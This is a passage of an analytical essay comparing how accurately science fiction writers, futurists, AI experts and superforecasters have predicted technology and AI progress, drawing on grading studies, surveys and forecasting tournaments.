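Arb's researchers collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. They searched for predictions by pattern-matching and by eye, and paid contractors to help score them. A prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if unambiguously wrong. The scorers also rated how relevant each prediction was to technology, ranking claims about what machines would be able to do highest, then claims about technology and the economy, then claims about technology and culture. They dropped predictions unrelated to technology.

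The researchers rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that people generally knew it already, a 2 that experts agreed on it, a 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend, a 4 that it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 that it was "prescient", with no trend to support it. Most predictions had no date, so the researchers usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Clarke's average was 37 years, so an undated prediction from 1960 became a forecast for 1997.

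The table gives Karnofsky's counts for predictions 30 or more years ahead. Difficult predictions are those rated 4 or 5, again excluding unclear cases.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring unclear cases | Share right, counting unclear cases as wrong | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
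| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Arb's own success rates differ from Karnofsky's mainly because of the unclear cases. Karnofsky ignores them, whereas the strict measure in Arb's spreadsheet counts a near miss as a failure, which lowers all three scores. Neither treatment is quite fair, because the category mixes statements too vague to grade with clear predictions that narrowly failed. Arb also included some shorter-range predictions that Karnofsky left out, and it kept correcting grades after publication, paying readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got changed.

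There are few difficult predictions, so luck could have changed these scores a lot. If we treat the predictions as independent, the 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the true success rates that fit the results) are 28% to 68% for Asimov, 39% to 76% for Clarke and 1% to 27% for Heinlein. Heinlein did worse than the other two, but there are too few predictions to tell whether Asimov or Clarke was better. All three scored higher when Karnofsky looked only at claims about what technology could do, with Asimov getting 11 of 15 right, Clarke 85 of 167 and Heinlein 14 of 34.

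### Asimov's visit to 2014

In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, written during the New York World's Fair, Asimov (1964) imagined the exhibits of fifty years later. He predicted that people would use a telephone's screen to see their callers and "for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". The scorers marked this right and difficult, and Karnofsky thinks it would have been an impressive prediction even in 2004. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel "a foot or two off the ground", which the scorers marked wrong. Of his difficult, dated predictions about technology, five were successes, four were unclear, and this was the only clear failure. He did well on robots, predicting that they would "neither be common nor very good in 2014".

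The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson also graded the essay, in Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* (2016). He counted about 50 specific predictions and judged a little over half of them right. He was most impressed that Asimov had identified population growth as the force that would dominate the next half-century. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) adds a third category for things that engineers can build but few people use, such as moving pavements, which are found in airports but not on city streets. Journalists were often more generous. Vice quotes NPR calling the predictions "right on" and Business Insider calling them "spot on".

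Gizmodo's *Asimov's 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative For 1964* argues that the predictions weren't original, because popular writers of the 1950s and early 1960s had already made all of them, and nearly all appear in a 1962–63 television series. If so, Asimov's accuracy should be compared with that of the ordinary magazine futurism of his day, which Arb didn't score.

### No baseline and no probabilities

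Without such a baseline, a success rate of 44% is hard to interpret. Anyone can score 100% by making safe predictions, such as that wars will continue. Arb rated predictions for difficulty to account for this, but the scorers already knew which predictions had come true. Their top grade was "prescient", a word that usually describes a prediction that came true. Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions succeeded more often than their easier ones, which is odd if the ratings measured difficulty. Clarke's 1986 prediction of electronically controlled car suspension counted as a success with a difficulty rating of 4, although Toyota had been selling cars with it since 1983.

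The writers also gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of these forecasts accurate, about the same rate as Asimov's and Clarke's. But Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of their estimates. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky then helped to run, takes this as their level of confidence and finds them grossly overconfident, though he allows that they may have meant something weaker. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.55 × 1.62 = 0.90, much worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Asimov may have been just as overconfident,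 or he may have thought each of his predictions only 50% likely.

### Clarke on thinking machines

Clarke's predictions about AI show how much a grade can depend on wording and timing. In *Profiles of the Future*, he wrote that the first genuine thinking machines "may be grown rather than constructed", and Arb marked this right. This describes the mechanism better than "Dial F for Frankenstein", his story from a few years later in which a telephone network becomes conscious, because training shapes a neural network without anybody writing its rules. But Clarke said only that this was possible, so no outcome could have proved him wrong. He was also extending "crude but very stimulating experiments" that scientists had already carried out.

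In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke expected AI to be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" by then. The scorers called this a near miss. They marked as wrong the book's claims that computers able to write programs would force thousands of programmers to retrain and that machines would work as psychotherapists. They finished scoring a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A scorer working in 2026 would probably say that Clarke's ideas were right but his dates were a few years too early.

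The scorers also graded predictions from invented scenes in the 1986 book, such as a bionic shoulder for a pitcher on an imaginary baseball team and a joke in which Clarke's word processor interrupts to tell him that he has used a phrase before. Arb otherwise used no fiction, which is the study's main limitation. Essayists usually choose claims they believe, while storytellers choose what suits the plot, and Clarke's two guesses about thinking machines differ in this way. The study also does not test writers who know little science, since all three had technical training, and NASA's *Arthur C. Clarke* calls Clarke an engineer and a scientist.

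Two graders can reach opposite verdicts even when they agree on the text of a prediction. Clarke wrote around 1960 that surgeons would one day operate "a world away from their patients", and that every hospital could then call on the best specialists. Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* counts this as a success because a surgeon in New York used a robot to remove the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg in 2001. Arb counts it as a failure, noting "Rare and dodgy". Big Issue judges whether remote surgery has ever been done, while Arb judges whether hospitals can rely on it, which is closer to Clarke's claim about every hospital.

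### Mediocre or worse

Gavin Leech (2022) of Arb gives the firm's verdict in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, writing that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky agrees, calling them "mediocre" as a group but not "hopeless". He finds Asimov impressive because so many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious, such as that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, while people planned a crewed mission. He thinks Clarke's successes were duller, and that Heinlein mostly predicted outlandish things about space travel and ruled out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel.

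Karnofsky then argues that the three writers gave little reasoning and seem to have guessed off the cuff, whereas today's AI forecasters survey hundreds of researchers, spend thousands of hours on reports and train themselves in calibration. Because of this greater effort, he expects their forecasts to be better than Asimov's. Even if they are only as good, he says, a claim as important as his own about AI would deserve serious attention.

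Critics of this reading doubt both the success rates and the argument from effort. They point out that Karnofsky dropped the near misses, and that the scorers graded statements a strict judge would reject as too vague. For example, Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery). The scorers read this as a prediction of cheap trips for ordinary people and marked it wrong, but one reader took it to mean that space travel would come as soon as somebody paid for it. Critics also suspect that institutions write long reports as much to look respectable as to be accurate.

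Karnofsky's argument needs evidence that effort improves forecasts decades ahead, and Kahn and Wiener's record doesn't provide it. They were professionals who worked hard on their forecasts, but they did about as well as two novelists guessing in their spare time, though the lists differ too much for a strict comparison. Karnofsky's claim that the writers weren't guessing blindly is better supported, because a prediction as specific as Asimov's about Mars could have failed in many ways. Even so, Asimov's list wouldn't have helped a reader in 1964 very much, since she couldn't have known which half of it to believe.

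### Ray Kurzweil's many scores

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, told Fortune (2017) that many futurists borrow from science fiction writers but lack a good method for predicting when things will happen. His own method is to extend trends in technology. He said that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in the late 1990s about 2009 were correct, a figure his admirers often repeat. He graded the predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), marking 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups.

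Stuart Armstrong organised an outside review of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reports that volunteers rated them true or weakly true 42% of the time and false or weakly false 46% of the time, and could not decide on the rest. A second group rated them true 30% of the time and false 57% of the time. Armstrong points out that these were not yes-or-no questions, so even 30% is much better than chance. He concludes that Kurzweil is "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

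Kurzweil did much worse at twenty years. Karnofsky reports that in a 2020 follow-up on Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, 52% of the verdicts were "false", and false or weakly false verdicts outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The 34 volunteers gave a verdict of "true" about 12% of the time, but only three of the 105 predictions had an average verdict that rounds to "true".

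The lowest score comes from a grader who took a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and gave credit only for those that had come true as written. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59, or 7%. One of the failures was a prediction that by the early 2000s machines would transcribe speech well enough for deaf people to follow a conversation. A generous grader could have given him the point because transcription software was on sale by then, but the software made too many mistakes to be of much use.

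Differences between graders can't explain the whole gap between 86% and 7%, because the 7% comes from a different list with different dates. The scores of 86%, 42% and 30% allow a fairer comparison, since all three concern Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. The choice of grader changed his score on those predictions by more than the gap between Asimov and Heinlein.

An average can also hide the prediction that matters most. In 1999 Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that if advanced AI did transform this century, Kurzweil would look prescient, "just on the early side". Some leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, so 2029 no longer looks especially early. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the date because of Kurzweil's poor results on other technologies.

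### Letting a language model grade

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for other writers would take a lot of labor. In early 2025, Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could do part of the work. Spicer gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to extract the predictions about technology and score them on Arb's scale. Across runs, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, while o1 was more consistent and found between 12 and 17.

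In a run that Spicer considered typical, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb did. It missed two about fertility, perhaps because it didn't classify them as technology, and two about space, which it may have merged with others. The model generally graded more harshly than the human scorers, and Spicer adjusted his instructions a few times to bring its scores closer to theirs. Its agreement with Arb is therefore partly a result of those adjustments, and the test covered only one article.

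Both models are now far behind the best available, and newer ones would probably miss fewer predictions. Ambiguous wording, such as Heinlein's "C.O.D.", would still need interpretation. The greater benefit would be scale. If grading took little work, researchers could grade thousands of forgotten magazine articles from 1964 the same way as Asimov's, giving them the baseline that Arb lacked.

### What the writers said about prophecy

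Most of these writers warned readers not to treat them as prophets. According to Big Issue, Asimov denied having any such power and cited his own story in which nobody would ever climb Everest, which was published months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had climbed it. Clarke called prediction "a discouraging and hazardous occupation" in 1964. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) quotes his remark but still praises his foresight, based on a few successes. Reactor quotes Ursula K. Le Guin's view that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive", but notes that many other authors are happy to make predictions.

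In Gizmodo's *Robert Heinlein's predictions for the Year 2000 (from 1952)*, Heinlein admits that some of his forecasts will be wrong, but boasts that "cautious predictions are sure to be wrong". He had the worst record of the three writers, and Clarke earned many of his points by predicting that progress would be unexciting.

In 2012, an audience member at the British Library asked the novelist Iain Banks what the future might bring. Banks replied that people often credit novelists like him with knowledge of the future, and that they are wrong to. Robinson, who was on stage with him, agrees in his Scientific American article. He writes that prediction comes down to studying history, looking hard at the present and then guessing, and that science fiction writers at least admit they are guessing. He contrasts futurists, who charge $10,000 to say what will happen, with novelists, who charge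 $10 to say what could happen.

If the writers weren't trying to predict, it isn't fair to blame them for their misses or give them much credit for their successes. But they often did try. Robinson himself wrote in 2016 that the singularity, the idea that AI will soon far outstrip human intelligence, "ignores many realities of the brain, computers, will, agency and history" as a prediction, and that he rolls his eyes at warnings about it. Ten years later, AI has not taken over the world, but a reader who trusted him would have been surprised by how much it can do.

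## Does technical knowledge of AI make forecasts better?

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all had technical training, so their scores are weak evidence about novelists without it. A better test is to compare people who know a technology well with people who don't. People who know AI well have forecast its progress somewhat better than others, but they still made very large errors, and their advantage depends on the question.

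### Futurists and insiders

The grader who scored Ray Kurzweil at 7% found him on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked the others on it too, hoping to learn which methods of prediction work. The highest score was 10%, for Patrick Dixon, who wrote the 1998 business book *Futurewise*. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that the grader read. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, had made predictions too vague to score.

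The grader then looked for people who had done better. In 2004 Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon, made nine predictions about his industry, mostly for the next five to ten years, and scored about 50%. Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives described their view of the internet in 1990s memos that later became public through an antitrust case. The grader couldn't score these the same way because the predictions had no dates, but judged them about as accurate as Yegge's and more ambitious. The executives expected the web browser to become a platform for other programs, as Windows was, and saw how this could keep Microsoft from controlling the internet.

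The grader's explanation is that Yegge and Gates knew their subjects in depth, while most of the futurists knew theirs only well enough for cocktail party conversation. Dixon noticed that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread. He thought calls would become so cheap that telephone companies would stop recording who had called whom. But a record of a call needs almost no storage, and Dixon expected storage to get much cheaper too. He was roughly right about the trend but wrong about its consequences because he didn't know how the technologies affected each other.

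This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the grader picked the successful forecasters from memory and admits that this may have biased the result. Yegge's score also rests on only nine predictions, so a forecaster with a true success rate anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters could easily have got the same score. Yegge also predicted moderate changes in his own trade, whereas the futurists predicted upheavals everywhere.

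Some of the grader's own cases also count against the explanation. Kaku, a working physicist who had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book, called Kurzweil's predictions preposterous. Steve Ballmer had access to as much information at Microsoft as Gates had had before him, yet he declared that the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. One can reply that Kaku didn't know how chips are made and that Ballmer misunderstood telephones, but if "deep knowledge" means whatever the successful forecasters had, no failed forecast could count as evidence against the explanation.

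The grader's best example is from 2012, when quite a few people at Google independently wanted the company to invest heavily in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its importance seemed obvious from inside the company, while novelists were still writing about robots with feelings. Working knowledge should give this sort of advantage, though a competitor with comparable information missed the opportunity for years.

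### A spreadsheet error

For several years, the best-known study of predictions of when AI would arrive suggested that expertise made no difference. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 such predictions and reported that they couldn't tell the experts' dates from anyone else's. Both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, as had earlier forecasters who turned out to be wrong.

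Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding about experts to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That label covered experts who gave a hunch without reasons and laymen who relied on what experts had told them, but not experts who gave reasons. As a result, I. J. Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

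Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people did for a living:

| Group | Put AI 10–25 years away | Put AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Forecast dates clearly differed by occupation, but not as one would expect if technical knowledge were the cause, because futurists' answers were closer to those of AGI researchers than other AI researchers' answers were. People who think AGI is near also have more reason to work on it, so the optimism may have come before the expertise. A forecast of "10 to 25 years" made in 2005 meant a date between 2015 and 2030. In 2026 that looks much better than "more than 75 years", and on that reading the futurists forecast better than mainstream AI researchers.

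Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". Published predictions are also a poor sample of opinion, because people with a striking date have more reason to publish it. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists, and most correctly did not expect human-level AI before 2014, but the whole poll appears in the dataset as a single prediction.

### Dates that kept moving

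*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a later poll in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 polled people who had published at leading AI conferences.

Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. But their expertise did not grow enough in that time to explain a 13-year shift, and rewording the question could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

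80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that all five groups of forecasters it reviews had shortened their estimates in recent years. This should worry anyone who relies on them, because forecasters who make full use of what they know should be about as likely to lengthen their next estimate as to shorten it. When every group keeps revising in the same direction, an outsider who knows nothing about neural networks could improve on the experts' dates by moving them earlier.

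Researchers also expected some advances too soon. In the 2016 survey, they forecast 32 narrower milestones as well. The median researcher gave even odds that AI would handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, and translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which later compared the 32 forecasts with events, judged that neither had happened, but conceded that such grading is "hard and subjective".

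### The 2022 tournament

A tournament is a better test, because everyone answers the same questions under the same scoring rule. The entrants usually include superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made them famous, had found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Superforecasters generally aren't specialists in the subjects they forecast, so comparing them with experts helps to separate forecasting skill from knowledge of the subject.

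In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions and published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

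| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so knowing the subject seems to have helped. But both groups did badly. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event and apply the two-outcome Brier formula, the experts average 1.17 and the superforecasters 1.64, both worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. All four questions depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so they amount to little more than one test.

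Another possible explanation for the experts' lead on AI is that specialists expect more from their own technology, whatever it is, and in these years that optimism made their AI forecasts more accurate. On two questions about climate technology, experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters, but less accurate. For 2024, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

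Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts made them much more accurate, but the medians still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes.

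The tournament's most relevant result for novelists is that a typical educated member of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of its participants. The public had neither the experts' knowledge nor the superforecasters' practice. A novelist who also lacks both would probably do about as well, unless writing fiction teaches something about forecasting that the rest of the public hasn't learned. The tournament didn't test this because it had no team of novelists.

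"Expert" is also a loose term here. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* examines the tournament's questions about the cost of training AI, and it pools the experts because too few specialised in AI. About two-thirds of that pool worked either on AI or on existential risk in general. The tournament is therefore better evidence about people who follow AI professionally than about people who build it.

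### A standing panel

The same institute now runs a larger project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month it collects forecasts from four kinds of expert (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists), as well as from superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of the four expert groups. If building AI systems gave people a very different view of AI's future, the computer scientists' forecasts should have differed from the economists'. But all of the experts follow AI closely, and that may be most of what a forecaster needs.

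The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of the panel's own members would judge, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the answers as the chances of each outcome. But a forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be certain that progress won't be rapid and that those 30% will be wrong. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

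*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of AGI collected in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' midpoint estimate for the year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

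On another question in the same survey, knowledge of AI made almost no difference to the median forecasts, which were all on course to be too low. The evaluation group METR measures the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and respondents were asked what it would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

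Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and doesn't build AI systems, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his and other people's forecasts with what happened in the following months. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

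People who were following AI closely had already done better on that question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents, answering about a year ahead, gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025. The result was 40.7%. They were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. If both groups had the same version of FrontierMath in mind, the earlier forecast was far better than the later one, and the main difference between the groups was probably how closely they had been watching the latest models.

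### The people who run the labs

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates well-known AI figures much less favorably. Of five settled forecasts, its compiler marks only the Olympiad gold medal as a hit. The misses include Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late fails a strict test of its date, but people who had planned around it would have been better prepared than those who had listened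 to the superforecasters.

Company leaders have an advantage because they see unreleased models. But they also raise money by promising rapid progress, so they would probably have been optimistic whatever they had seen. When a technology moves faster than most people expect, the most optimistic group will make the most accurate forecasts even if it has no special knowledge. Forecasts from a period of slower progress help to separate optimism from knowledge. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He knew as much about the programs of his day as anyone, and he was wrong by decades.

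### An artist grades himself

On December 5, 2022, five days after the release of ChatGPT, Yitz, a member of the web forum LessWrong, posted a list of predictions for the next three years. Yitz, who goes by that name only, is an "artist, writer, and human being" who makes video games. On the last day of 2025, Yitz gave each prediction a letter grade in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (Yitz, 2025).

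The 31 predictions include some about Yitz's private life and one that the sun would rise, which got an A+. Nineteen concern AI, and seven of those are about what AI would be able to do, such as fool an ordinary American in a ten-minute conversation by the end of 2022, or win an achievement in a randomly chosen video game by the end of 2023. Five of the seven got a D or an F. The prediction that AI would match human experts on the MATH test in 2023, when the best system scored 84.3%, got a B+, and the prediction that it would write a book with a mostly consistent plot got an A+.

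The other twelve predictions concern how people and institutions would respond to AI, and seven of them got a B− or better. As Yitz predicted, artists sued over the use of their work as training data, and companies began replacing customer support staff. Students and teachers both automated their homework, and schools responded with more surveillance. Lawmakers and public opinion slowed the spread of self-driving cars. Yitz wrongly predicted that AI would cause a mass-casualty accident, after which a chatbot would publicly take the blame, and that a well-respected intellectual would announce that AI was sentient.

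The artist's predictions about people did better than those about machines, but there were far too few to rule out luck. The results also depend on generous grading. Commenters objected to the A+ for the book, because a human author had guided the chatbot for months. They also objected to an A for the prediction that somebody from the rationalist movement would commit a serious crime to slow AI down. The crimes Yitz had in mind had other motives, and Yitz cut the grade to a D+. The successful predictions about people were also often easy. For example, programmers had filed a lawsuit over AI training data a month before Yitz predicted one from artists.

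Yitz's errors about AI's abilities mostly came from expecting too much too soon, while the tournament's experts, also forecasting in 2022, expected too little. Yitz's forecast for the MATH test was closer than theirs. This doesn't show that an artist's judgement is better than an expert's, since Yitz gave no probabilities and got most of the other questions of this kind wrong. Yitz also wasn't a complete outsider, having spent years on a forum where people discuss AI constantly. The State of AI Report, an annual review by technology investors who follow the field for a living, lists 33 of its 69 one-year forecasts since 2018 (48%) as correct, though these are also self-graded.

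### Questions about machines

It seems natural to ask people with technical knowledge how and when AGI will arrive, and to ask novelists about incentives, institutions and human reactions. There is a good case that technical knowledge helps in predicting how AGI will arrive, since fiction offered many routes and no way to choose among them. The Google employees of 2012 backed the right route because they had seen it work.

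But the knowledge has to be of the right kind. A leading expert on rule-based programs in 1980 might well have dismissed neural networks because of that expertise. A novelist can also get technical knowledge from others, as Richard Powers did.

The claim that technical knowledge improves forecasts is hardest to defend on timing. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, though mathematicians could take several years to validate the result formally. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The mixed panel of 2025, which included economists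 and policy specialists, came closer. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve it, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded AI companies, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Both men had technical knowledge, so technical knowledge can't explain why Schmidt was right and Marcus was wrong. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea.

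Todd attributes some of his other errors to arithmetic. He had treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%, but on the curve AI was following, it was similar to a rise from 10% to 20%. After five steps, a score of 2% reaches 12% if it gains two points each time and 64% if it doubles each time. The doubling has to stop before 100%, so the curve eventually flattens. A forecaster can learn this in an afternoon without training a neural network, and it would have improved a forecast of AI's progress more than a lot of engineering knowledge would have.

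Forecasters still have to know which trend to extrapolate. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and Todd couldn't tell whether that would last. Technical knowledge should help answer such questions, and the tournament's experts did better than its superforecasters. But the experience of 2022 to 2026 suggests that for predicting dates a few years ahead, having recent data and being willing to believe it helped more than knowing how the systems work.

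### Questions about people

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to make backpropagation famous, is a familiar example of a technical expert misjudging a question about people. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would read scans better than they did. AI Forecast Ledger lists this forecast as a miss. Hinton knew as much as anybody about what neural networks could learn to recognize, but he was less well placed to judge how hospitals buy equipment, who takes the blame for a missed tumour, and what radiologists do besides looking at scans. Someone without his technical knowledge, such as a novelist who had spent a month in a radiology department, might have foreseen these obstacles.

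Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar mistake in "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his major predictions as on track and only one as clearly wrong. He predicted that open-source models, which anybody can download and run, would fade, but that depended on what rival companies and countries would choose to give away. The scenario AI 2027, which had a former OpenAI employee among its forecasters, was also reasonably accurate about the technology, though *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

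Forecasts about the economy also succeeded without requiring much engineering knowledge. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and it had none. But a mechanical rule that always predicts no change is usually right over such a short period.

The exception that most weakens the division is how much companies will spend on AI, which seems like a question about incentives that an economist or a shrewd novelist could answer. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by about 6% to 11% a year, and experts estimated about 6% to 20%, while the research group Epoch estimated between 34% and 91%. Over a decade, spending would nearly triple at 11% a year and grow almost nineteenfold at 34%. Superforecasters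 later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

To predict that spending, one had to know that larger networks kept getting better, because this gave companies a reason to build them. In the 1990s, Microsoft's executives similarly foresaw the fight over the browser because they understood what browsers would soon be able to do. A forecaster who misjudges what a machine can do will also misjudge how people behave when their behaviour depends on it.

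Technical knowledge matters least for questions that assume the machine already exists. Čapek could work out what factory owners would do with cheap robots without knowing how to build one, but his play offers no way to predict whether such robots will exist by 2035.

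## What can imagination add to surveys and trend lines?

The best AI forecasts of the past few years came from people who had recent data and believed it, which doesn't require a novelist's imagination. Advocates of imagination are concerned instead with futures that break the trend or depend on something nobody is measuring. Their argument has five steps.

1. Trend lines extend quantities that people already measure, and surveys collect answers to questions that somebody thought of asking.
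2. Some important futures involve a break in the trend, or something that the survey left out.
3. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a future before somebody has thought of it.
4. Evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that nobody holds.
5. Writers of speculative fiction think of futures that forecasters miss, so forecasters should pay attention to them.

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues accept that extrapolation "assumes continuity" and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Between 2019 and 2025, for example, the length of the software tasks that AI agents could finish with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend gives a projected date for agents managing a week's work. But the trend doesn't account for a blockade of Taiwan that would cut off the supply of chips, or a new kind of network that could learn from a thousandth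 of the text that current ones need.

### Starting from zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an odd possibility, such as AGI arriving through a small network trained on very little text. She then sees an experimental result that is ten times likelier if the possibility is true than if it is false. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, she multiplies the odds by ten, from 2:98 to 20:98. Her new probability is 20 ÷ (20 + 98), or about 17%. A colleague who gave the same possibility a 0% chance would stay at 0% after seeing the result, because ten times zero is zero.

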